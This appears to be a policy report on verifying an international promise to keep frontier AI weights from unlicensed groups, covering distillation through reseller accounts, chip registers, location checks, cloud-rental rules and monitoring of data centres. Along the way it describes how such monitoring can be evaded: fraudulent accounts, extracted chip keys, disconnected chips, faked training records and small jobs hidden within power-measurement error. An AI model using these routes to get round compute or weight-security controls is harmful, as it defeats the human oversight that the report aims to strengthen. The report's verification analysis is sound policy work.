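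If a criminal gang distilled an American model, the American government would have to explain how the gang got access. The government is the accuser in the present dispute, but under the promise it would have to answer for capabilities that leave its companies. It might therefore prefer to keep quiet, as it might after a theft. If the student model crossed the threshold, the country where the gang trained it would also have to answer for it.

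### Customers nobody has identified

A state can hardly guarantee how customers will behave when its companies do not know who they are. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the distillers it described used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. In such a case, the provider knows at best which accounts belong to the reseller, and the people behind them may be in another country.

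A state can still require its companies to check who their customers are. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes distillers had exploited most often. An agreement could also require resellers to identify their own customers, keep those records for an agreed period and show them to the provider on request. It could require providers to warn one another about linked accounts, as Anthropic already does with other AI companies and cloud firms.

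Identity checks on everyone would be expensive and intrusive for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so the strictest checks should apply to models without safeguards, such as Mythos 5.2. Someone who tried to distil hacking skills from Fable 5 would have received many of the answers from the weaker Opus 4.8 because of Fable 5's classifiers. The distilled model would still have gained general coding ability, which is also useful for hacking.

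Inspectors could test the provider's checks on new customers by trying to get past them. If they applied for 50 accounts with false papers and the provider rejected every application, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of similar attempts would succeed. The result would apply only to the kinds of false papers they tried, and inspectors would learn little from it about customers who sign up honestly and then sell their accounts. To catch those sales, the provider would have to monitor approved accounts for changes in use, and inspectors would need to see a sample of what it found.

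## Tracking AI chips

A group can train its own model without a leaked copy or another model's answers, but it needs thousands of specialised chips for months. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, so inspectors can count them far more easily than copies of a file. If inspectors know where nearly all the chips are and what the large clusters are doing, they can support the claim that no unlicensed group is training a covered model from scratch. They learn much less about whether someone is running a stolen copy, because that takes few chips.

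### Training a model and running one

The number of chips in a training run is the total computation divided by what one chip can do in the time available. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a 16-bit format, about 40% of its top speed. For a run of 10²⁶ operations lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

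With 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their top speed, about 12,000 might do.

To run the finished model, the operator mainly needs enough memory to hold it. Eight H200s have just enough for a trillion weights at one byte each. The older H100 has only 80 gigabytes, so holding the weights would take 13, and in practice the operator would need 16 (two standard servers) to leave room for the users' text.

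| | Training with 10²⁶ operations | Running a trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 29,000 for 100 days | 16 for a month |
| Chip-hours | 70 million | 11,500 |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | $139 million | $23,000 |
| Power, including cooling | About 40 megawatts | About 22 kilowatts |
| Random checks for a 95% chance of noticing the missing chips | About 100 | About 171,000 |

The rental price is an assumption. The last row comes from applying the IAEA's sampling formula to a register of a million chips, assuming that the group's chips are registered but missing from their declared locations.

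The figure of 29,000 chips will fall. If the computation needed for a given ability drops threefold a year, the slowest rate in the range Barnett cites, then four years from now a group could train an equally able model on about 360 H100s. The hypothetical hacking specialist Birch would need about 1,450 today. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, which would bring in more universities and ordinary companies.

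### Counting chips from the factory

A chip register would give every chip a number at the factory, and each owner would report selling, moving or destroying it. Factories are the natural starting point because so few make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nanometres, a measure of how fine the circuits are. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the most advanced production.

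Following the chips after that is laborious. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate. Nobody could do that for millions of chips. Baker and colleagues would instead have inspectors check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, supported by cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers. They suggest that owners of small quantities could be exempt. That makes sense for finding secret training runs, but an exemption for anyone with fewer than 100 chips would leave out enough chips to run six copies of a trillion-weight model.

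A new register would also start with a large gap, because it would not include the chips already sold. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about half a million H100s in 2023 and was on course to ship 1.5 to 2 million more in 2024. Inspectors could trace many of these chips through their owners, but not those whose owners want to hide them.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, says that AI chips are indisputably reaching countries where American rules forbid them, including China, but that the exact volume is unknown. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be enough for almost five simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations. The uncertainty in the estimate is several times larger than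 the number of chips in one such run, which is a problem for any attempt to account for all the chips.

Individual cases illustrate how the trade works. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, traced restricted Nvidia chips that reached China through university purchases and through Southeast Asia. It also examined the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a New York Times report of a vendor arranging a shipment worth over $100 million in Shenzhen, and a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If those 8,000 chips matched the H100, they would take almost a year to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, but they could immediately run 500 copies of a trillion-weight model.

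These smuggling cases show that a seller can move thousands of chips without the authorities knowing where they ended up. Most known buyers of smuggled chips are companies and institutions that a government might well license, so the cases aren't evidence that criminal groups are building clusters, but a dealer willing to supply a sanctioned company might also supply a gang.

China's position makes a joint count harder. The United States has decided to let Chinese companies buy H200s, but Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that this is not changing China's drive to make its own chips. A complete register would therefore need figures from Chinese factories, which the United States cannot collect through its export rules. It would also need Chinese companies to declare chips bought from smugglers. They would be unlikely to do so if the United States could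 use the declarations to prosecute their suppliers, so the agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips already in the country.

### Confirming where a chip is

Inspectors can visit a data centre and read the numbers off the chips. They can also check from a distance by measuring how quickly a chip answers a message. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

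distance ≤ 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A quick reply from a chip is good evidence that it has not been moved, but a slow one only gives inspectors a reason to look. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets an answer in four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a slow network.

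*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the American think tank IAPS, found this method less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export control. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET considers a central system of this kind, backed by physical inspections, the most feasible option, and expects it to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it calls the cost "non-trivial" and says the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

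Scher and Thiergart note that the secret key is a weak point here too, because anyone who extracts it could answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip is somewhere else. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Inspectors then know only that it has stopped responding, which also happens when a chip breaks or sits in a warehouse. A gang can run a copied model on its own server without an internet connection, so keeping the chip offline doesn't stop it from using the model.

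Even a correct location doesn't show who is using a chip or for what, and inspectors need to know both. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats checks on the user and the use separately from checks on location. Tracking location is still useful, because inspectors would learn a good deal from discovering that 29,000 chips had left their declared site, so the Tech Policy Press article goes too far in concluding that tracking is not feasible at scale.

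American law does not yet require chips to report their location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would have required exporters to fit advanced chips with "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives had privately told Congressman Bill Foster that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Foster. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

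By November, Congress was considering the bill as part of the annual defence act, with the final text due in December. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose timed replies, inspections or other mechanisms. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions only "periodic" inspections, which would let an operator move chips before a predictable visit. An operator would struggle to move 29,000 chips in time but could easily move 16.

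The bill also covers only chips exported or transferred abroad. It would not cover a gang's server in Ohio or chips made in China for Chinese customers. In the meantime, American officials have hidden tracking devices in selected shipments they consider likely to be diverted, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) notes, quoting Reuters. These devices can show where a crate went, but not where the chips go after it is unpacked.

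### Checking what the chips are doing

An unlicensed group could rent a cluster in a declared data centre instead of owning one, and tell the operator that it was simulating the weather. Baker and colleagues set out what a verifier would have to establish to rule this out, and describe three ways to do so with hardware. Their other three methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

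| What the verifier has to establish | Features built into the chip | Network taps | Analog sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared jobs are what the operator says they are | The chip signs a record of each job | Compare sampled traffic with the declared job | Rerun random parts of the job |
| Declared models and data follow the rules | Test them in a sealed part of the chip | Test them on separate trusted chips | Test them on separate trusted chips |
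| Known data centres do no undeclared work | Check the signed records for gaps | Look for traffic that no declared job explains | Look for power use that no declared job explains |
| There are no hidden clusters | Chips refuse unapproved work | Trace chips from the factory, or lock the servers | Trace chips from the factory, or lock the servers |

A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest row.

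Features built into the chip would give the most detailed view. They start with secure boot, which prevents a chip from running unapproved basic software. That software could then sign a record of which code, data and model produced each result. But the owner keeps the chips in his own building and can attack them for as long as he likes. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security chip, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip.

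Network taps are separate devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips. Since both sides can examine the design, neither has to trust the chipmaker. Taps are easiest to add to the cables between servers. Giving them access to all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign the proprietary hardware that connects the chips, and the operator to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. A Chinese operator using an American tap, or an American operator using a Chinese one, would also want proof that the tap contained no hidden transmitter.

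Analog sensors measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals from outside the chip, so they suit older chips. They cannot reveal which model a chip is training, so Baker and colleagues pair them with a second check on the declared job. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun the training for those intervals on trusted chips and check whether it produces nearly the same weights.

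This check needs a fairly large trusted cluster. Suppose a developer divides its 29,000-chip run into 1,000 intervals and fakes 50 of them to hide other work. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips could repeat about 35 intervals in 100 days, which gives an 84% chance of picking at least one fake. Inspectors might still not recognise it, because a developer may be able to construct weights that pass the comparison without having done the training. Researchers have proposed further tests against this, but no complete solution exists.

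For their July 2025 report, Baker and colleagues consulted 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they identified. They still conclude that both the on-chip and off-chip layers "will likely be circumventable" until researchers make substantial progress. The report describes work that governments and companies would have to start, so two governments that signed an agreement now could not order the equipment.

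Ansari's April 2026 survey rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use. Ansari judged that governments could use some immediately, including physical inspections, cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring and export controls. Chip registers, timed location checks and identity checks on renters needed engineering but no fundamental research. Counters that measure a chip's computation, proofs that a training run happened as declared and remote off-switches needed research and development. Ansari rated as speculative a scheme requiring several governments to approve a large training run before it starts.

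The mechanisms a treaty would need most were therefore mostly the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that deploying them widely enough would take four more. If the firms began in January 2027, the controls would be widely enough deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips that lack these controls.

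Ansari reviewed published work without testing any devices, and used the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings also cover treaties more demanding than this promise. To support the claim about secret training, two governments could begin with inspections, sales records and power bills, which already exist. This evidence would be weaker than a working on-chip counter could provide, but inspectors would find it hard to miss a 40-megawatt cluster in a building they can enter.

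### A small job inside a large data centre

Power readings and predictions of how much power a job should use are both inexact. If their combined error is 1% at a site with 30,000 H100s, it could hide the power use of 300 chips, enough to run 18 copies of a trillion-weight model at 16 chips each. Detecting a single copy would require an error below about 0.05%.

Baker and colleagues designed their system for workloads that run on thousands of chips for months. They concede that small-scale use of a frontier model could go undetected within the margin of error of analog sensors.

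On-chip features and network taps record what AI chips compute or exchange, so they might reveal even a small job. A developer could also encrypt every copy of its weights so that only chips with these features could decrypt them. Inspectors might then be able to confirm that the model had stayed on monitored chips and that they knew of every use.

For this to work, the weights could never exist in readable form anywhere else, including on the machines that trained them. Every chip that received a key would need security features its owner could not defeat. As a rough indication of the cost, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps would have to sit between individual chips, not just between servers, because eight H200s in a single server can run the model without sending weights or intermediate results outside it.

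Ansari argues that hardware security need not be perfect, because even a state with a specialised laboratory could not physically alter thousands of chips one by one. This is a good argument about training but a much weaker one here, because an attacker needs only to defeat the protection on eight chips or extract the weights from one server.

A server that a gang bought second-hand would have none of this equipment. The gang would have nothing to run on it unless the encryption failed, but a single failure could release a copy that inspectors would miss even if they monitored every licensed data centre perfectly. Full monitoring would mostly make theft harder and would do nothing about published weights.

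### Chips for rent

Renting chips requires no smuggling and no wait for delivery. Until November 2026, American export rules mostly did not restrict it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A company that could not legally import a chip could therefore remotely use the same chip in another country.

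A rule that took effect on 19 November narrows this gap. Bessent's department, the Treasury, wrote it with the National Security Council, according to BIS (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies that are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements.

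"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. An H100 has a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take over ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations and 38 days to complete one of 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s, enough to run a trillion-weight model, are about 2% of the threshold.

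The rule applies to customers according to where they are headquartered, so it would cover a Chinese company licensed by Beijing but not a European criminal group. It could still help verify the promise, because data centres have to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A verifier could ask to see their ownership records.

Identity checks on everyone who rents many chips would go further. The provider would establish who owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari summarises, would also have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of the regulatory limit, without looking at code or data. If that warning came at 1% of the chip-hours in a 10²⁶-operation training run, it would come after 700,000 chip-hours. A group running a stolen model on 16 chips would take five years to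 use that many.

These checks have a reasonable chance of working for a large run. A front company can invent a director, but it also has to explain where $139 million came from, probably to its bank as well. The company could split the work among 100 accounts so that none went far over the warning level. Providers would then have to compare records, as Anthropic and other AI companies already do to catch distillers. The United States and China would each have to arrange this among their own cloud companies, then decide how much to tell each other about customers in third countries.

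A customer who spends $23,000 a month looks like any small business. Providers could demand identity documents from every such customer, but a criminal who can open a bank account under a false name can probably rent 16 chips under that name too. A provider with permission to inspect the machines could search for files that match the register of covered models, but it would miss an altered or encrypted copy.

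### Hidden sites and distributed training

Governments can look for undeclared data centres with satellite photographs, electricity records and infrared images, since a 40-megawatt cluster gives off heat day and night. These methods cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. A determined state could put the chips underground or in a factory that already used a lot of power, but Baker and colleagues point out that concealment creates other traces. Building an underwater data centre, for example, would probably involve one of the few contractors that know how to do it.

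Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, largely because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. They suggest that sites with as few as about 5,000 chips each could work together on a large training run. Six such sites could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days if splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency. In practice it causes some, because the sites have to keep exchanging training updates.

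Training a model across distant sites is becoming easier. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to ten billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Even the largest of these models is 100 times smaller than one with a trillion weights, and it is still unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier. Ansari also cites Mueller's sceptical argument that AI computation is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling computer networks in general. If distributed training does reach frontier scale, looking for large buildings will be much less useful.

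Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. Text needs little capacity, since even 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, comes to about three megabits per second. One full update of a trillion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, is two terabytes, which would take 18 days to send over a link of ten megabits per second. For a distributed training run that exchanged only 200 updates, sending them would take ten years, although better compression could shorten that considerably.

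Inspectors could confirm such a limit by examining the cables, without seeing any code. But the limit deliberately allows a group of chips to be used to answer questions, so it would not stop someone from running a copied model.

Splitting a run across several sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. A group that spread 29,000 chips over 58 sites, with 500 at each, might hide every building from satellites, but if the chips had been registered, they would be missing from their declared locations. Inspectors with access to those locations who checked about 100 of the million registered chips at random would probably find at least one missing.

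## Deciding whether the promise was kept

A verifier will usually have no leaked copy to examine. A year of audits, monitoring and searches will have found nothing, and each government will have to decide how much that should reassure it.

### How to read a year without an alarm

Let p be the chance of a leak during the year, as judged beforehand, and let d be the share of leaks that the system catches. If the system never raises a false alarm, the chance that a leak happened in a quiet year is

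p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20%, so 200 of 1,000 such years contain a leak. A system that catches 30% of leaks misses 140 of them, and the 800 years without a leak are quiet too. The chance that a quiet year contains a leak is therefore 140 in 940, or about 15%. A system that catches 90% of leaks misses only 20, so the chance falls to 20 in 820, or about 2%.

As with distillation tests, the answer depends on how likely a rival thought a leak was at the start. A rival who starts at 50% will still put the chance of a leak at 41% after a year in which the weaker system detects nothing, or at 9% if the stronger system detects nothing.

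*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI-written documents that a checker has time to examine only in part. In one example, two of a document's 40 claims are false and the checker examines five. The checker will miss both errors about 76% of the time, so if the document passes, a 20% suspicion of errors would fall only to 16%. An inspector who visits a few of many storage sites has much the same problem.

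Real systems also raise false alarms. If 5% of clean years produce one, a quiet year means almost the same as before, but an alarm is weaker evidence of a violation. Under the weaker system, 40% of the years with an alarm would be clean, compared with 18% under the stronger one.

Leaked copies also don't expire. If the risk of a leak stays at 20% a year and the system can detect a leak only in the year it happens, then after five years with no leak detected, the chance that at least one copy has leaked is 55% under the weaker system and 12% under the stronger one. However, many years without a detected leak under the stronger system would be a reason to think that 20% was too high.

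Detection rates could come from exercises, such as companies trying to steal their own weights or inspectors applying for accounts with false papers. Past leaks are a poor guide because nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed. The results for each route are also hard to combine, because the overall rate depends on which routes leakers use. If monitors catch 95% of leaks over the network but only 10% of those on portable drives, a careful thief will choose the drive. The overall detection rate would be 78% if four-fifths of leakers used the network, but 27% if one-fifth did. Nobody has measured a detection rate for a whole AI verification regime, so the 30% and 90% above are only illustrations.

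### What an attack reveals about the model behind it

A leak may first come to light when someone uses the model. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, using software designed for testing an organisation's own defences. They combined it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

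Neither source of AI requires anyone to steal weights, so these attacks are mainly a reason to look at open releases and customer checks.

Victims can often identify the attack software from the traffic it generates. The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Finding Artex on a network therefore doesn't identify the attacker, nor does it identify the model, because attackers can pair such software with different models.

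To identify the model, investigators need more direct evidence. If the attack used a hosted model, the provider may find the victim's network addresses in its records, unless it has already deleted them. If police seize the attacker's server, they can compare the weights on it with those of registered models. Otherwise, investigators may have only scripts and emails, which a person could have edited.

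A sophisticated attack is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it looks. Lawfare cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open model released within about two months of the closed models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Kimi was competitive with them on structured security tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws. An attack at the level of Mythos Preview would have been suspicious in May 2026, when no open model was known to match it. By October, the attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.3 instead. Even in May, a skilled team might have managed the attack without a frontier model.

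The attacks agencies know about are also an unrepresentative sample. The NCSC said current tools are noisy and so easy to detect, but warned that future ones might not be. Someone who stole a restricted model would have good reason to use it quietly, so the lack of stolen models among the NCSC's cases is not very reassuring.

### Gift, tolerance, negligence or theft

Suppose police find a covered model on a gang's server and a provenance test links it to a licensed company. The file would be the same whether the company's government gave the model away, ignored a leak, or failed to enforce basic security, or whether thieves stole the model despite good security.

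| Finding | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate transfer | Orders, payments, or official help with installing the model | Officials reported the loss before outsiders discovered it |
| Tolerated leakage | Officials received warnings and did nothing | Prompt arrests, closed accounts or repairs |
| Negligence | Failed audits, missing logs, open accounts of former staff | A recent and thorough audit that the company passed |
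| Theft despite good security | Intact logs that show how an intruder beat the agreed measures | Measures that existed only on paper |

Some evidence has more than one possible explanation. Missing logs may mean that a company was careless, or that someone erased the record of a transfer. Intent is hardest to establish, because an order to hand over a model may be unwritten and known only to a few officials. Whistleblowers and interviews may be the only way to learn of such an order, and Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims.

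Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations. A provider or government can usually notice a violation on its own premises or territory sooner than an international verifier can. Suspicion then falls on the party named in its report, or on the provider or government itself if it fails to report the violation.

A government that gave a model to a militia could pass this test by reporting a theft the next day. An honest government could also fail to notice a real theft. Companies could make theft reports more credible by sending the other side a hash of their access logs every day. If they shared the logs after an incident, investigators could check that nobody had changed them since the hash was sent, but this check would miss a false entry made on the day itself.

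The dispute over distillation shows how hard it is to prove tolerance. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China rejected as "groundless" the American agencies' September advisory, which alleged "Chinese government awareness". A formal notice naming the companies and accounts would make a later judgement easier, because China could no longer claim ignorance. If the same accounts were still active two months later, the evidence that China tolerated them would be much stronger.

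Courts have sometimes inferred from circumstantial evidence what a government knew. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albanian lookouts must have noticed the minelaying and Albania had warned nobody. The court said that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but lets the victim rely more on circumstantial evidence.

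A similar inference might be reasonable for a reseller that openly ran thousands of accounts for months. It would be much weaker for a single engineer who copied a file one evening, since the government would have had nothing to notice.

### Why a government may refuse to show the evidence

Access logs and staff interviews would help distinguish theft from complicity, but they would also help a spy who wanted to steal the next model. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this tradeoff between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control in general.

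In a model of arms control, one state can arm in secret and another monitors it. An agreement is possible only if monitoring makes detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If deterrence requires a 60% chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 40% chance would expose too many secrets, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would be better off with one.

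Monitoring does not have to be perfect. In the model, a cheat's chance of exposure in a given period is

λ + τ(1 − λ)

Here λ is the chance that the secret programme succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitors notice it if it has not. With λ at 50% and τ at 30%, the chance of exposure is 65%. The formula assumes that everyone learns of a success at once. A government that secretly gave a model to a militia could succeed without anyone noticing, which would leave only the monitors' 30% chance of catching it. A promise about weights therefore needs better monitoring than one about a weapon that nobody could hide once it was finished. Deterrence also works only on governments that are tempted to cheat, and does nothing about careless companies in their countries.

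Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. In the 1990s it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the security office that concealed its weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Similarly, an AI company that refuses to show its logs may be hiding a breach or protecting itself from theft.

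Negotiators can sometimes ease the conflict with a narrower check. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited inspections. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Checking a model's hash on a jointly secured computer is similarly narrow. But to find out who copied a file, investigators need names and times, which are harder to separate from a company's secrets. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, if both sides can find one they trust.

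Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Records of chip use, for example, could reveal how often a company runs experiments. A rival could combine them with satellite images, hiring data and power consumption to work out when the next model is due. It could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. A government that fears this will release less data, which leaves the rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country will then demand more access, which will increase the fear of spying.

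Daley is writing about declared training runs, but access logs could be at least as sensitive. The history in Coe and Vaynman's paper is more encouraging. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, largely because satellites had by then made it possible to count missiles without entering the other country. Both the satellites and the sensor at the missile plant made agreement easier because they improved detection without exposing much else.

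Daley wants a regime to have the same property, which he calls filterability. The inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody has shown that this is possible for AI computing when the adversary is a state.

### Three inspections or seven

A government still has to decide how much uncertainty it can accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

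The United States had been reducing the number of inspections it requested. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) explained that his government had lowered its request from between 12 and 20 to between 8 and 10. It lowered the request again, to seven, in February 1963, according to TIME. An April newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a Western offer believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year. Khrushchev had told Kennedy that inspections were unnecessary and that he had offered two or three only for the sake of an agreement. Officials in Kennedy's administration also disagreed with one another about the right number, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

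Research supported some of this movement. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that better records had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. By August 1962 the Americans expected only 10 to 15 events of that size to remain unidentified each year.

Suppose there were 12, and inspectors chose among them at random.

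| Secret tests among the 12 events | Chance that three inspections reach at least one | Chance that seven do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 58% |
| 3 | 62% | 95% |

Seven inspections are clearly better, but seismologists could not determine whether a 25% chance of exposure would deter Khrushchev or how much one hidden test would harm the United States, because those were political judgements.

Khrushchev withdrew his offer on 15 July 1963, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions without inspections. Underground tests remained legal, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

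In hindsight, some of the American doubts were excessive. In 1959 an air force seismologist told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, the number had proved to be about zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the end of the 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the Americans wanted in 1963.

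Critics of the test ban also argued that the Soviets could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real but hard to exploit. By 1965, an American project to test it had spent over $3.2 million without starting to build its cavity. A thief can copy a model onto a drive far more easily, so people who doubt that an AI agreement can catch every evasion have a better case than the critics did in 1963.

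### Testing the monitors together

Rivals can narrow such a dispute by testing their methods together before they negotiate. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could cooperate to detect seismic events (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). The group designed a worldwide monitoring system and tried out its ideas in a series of global tests. *GSETT 3* (1994) describes plans for the third test, which was meant to run under realistic conditions and began full operation in January 1995. The verification system in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty used concepts the group had developed.

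The group's work took two decades, which is far too long for AI, and Daley notes that the group could draw on established arms control institutions. Even after that work, the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents still doubted that anyone could verify it.

For AI, Daley proposes short, repeated trials, which could begin as separate national exercises or as unofficial ones. The participants would agree beforehand which attackers to simulate, disclose who paid for the work, let others repeat it and publish the range of uncertainty. A trusted panel would keep the most sensitive methods secret so that the results did not help thieves.

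One such trial could use a harmless file the size of a frontier model. If the monitors caught 28 of 40 attempts by testers to smuggle it out, the measured detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. A year with no detections would then lower a 20% suspicion to between about 4% and 10%. The governments might still disagree about whether 10% was acceptable, but neither could plausibly claim that the monitors caught nearly every attempt of this kind or almost none.

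### What a response can achieve

Daley writes that if a regime detects a violation only after someone has copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks during training, but they would not help if someone steals the model after it is finished.

Potential victims can still use the information to repair the flaws that the escaped model is best at finding. This is most useful in the first few months, before open models catch up. The information could be sent through the incident channel, if someone at the other end responds. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that named contacts and agreed categories of incident could help clarify facts early in a crisis, even without strategic trust.

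After a leak, inspectors can find out how the copy of the model got out and whether other models got out the same way, though they cannot retrieve the copy. They would need access within hours, before anyone could alter the logs. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention give access much more slowly.

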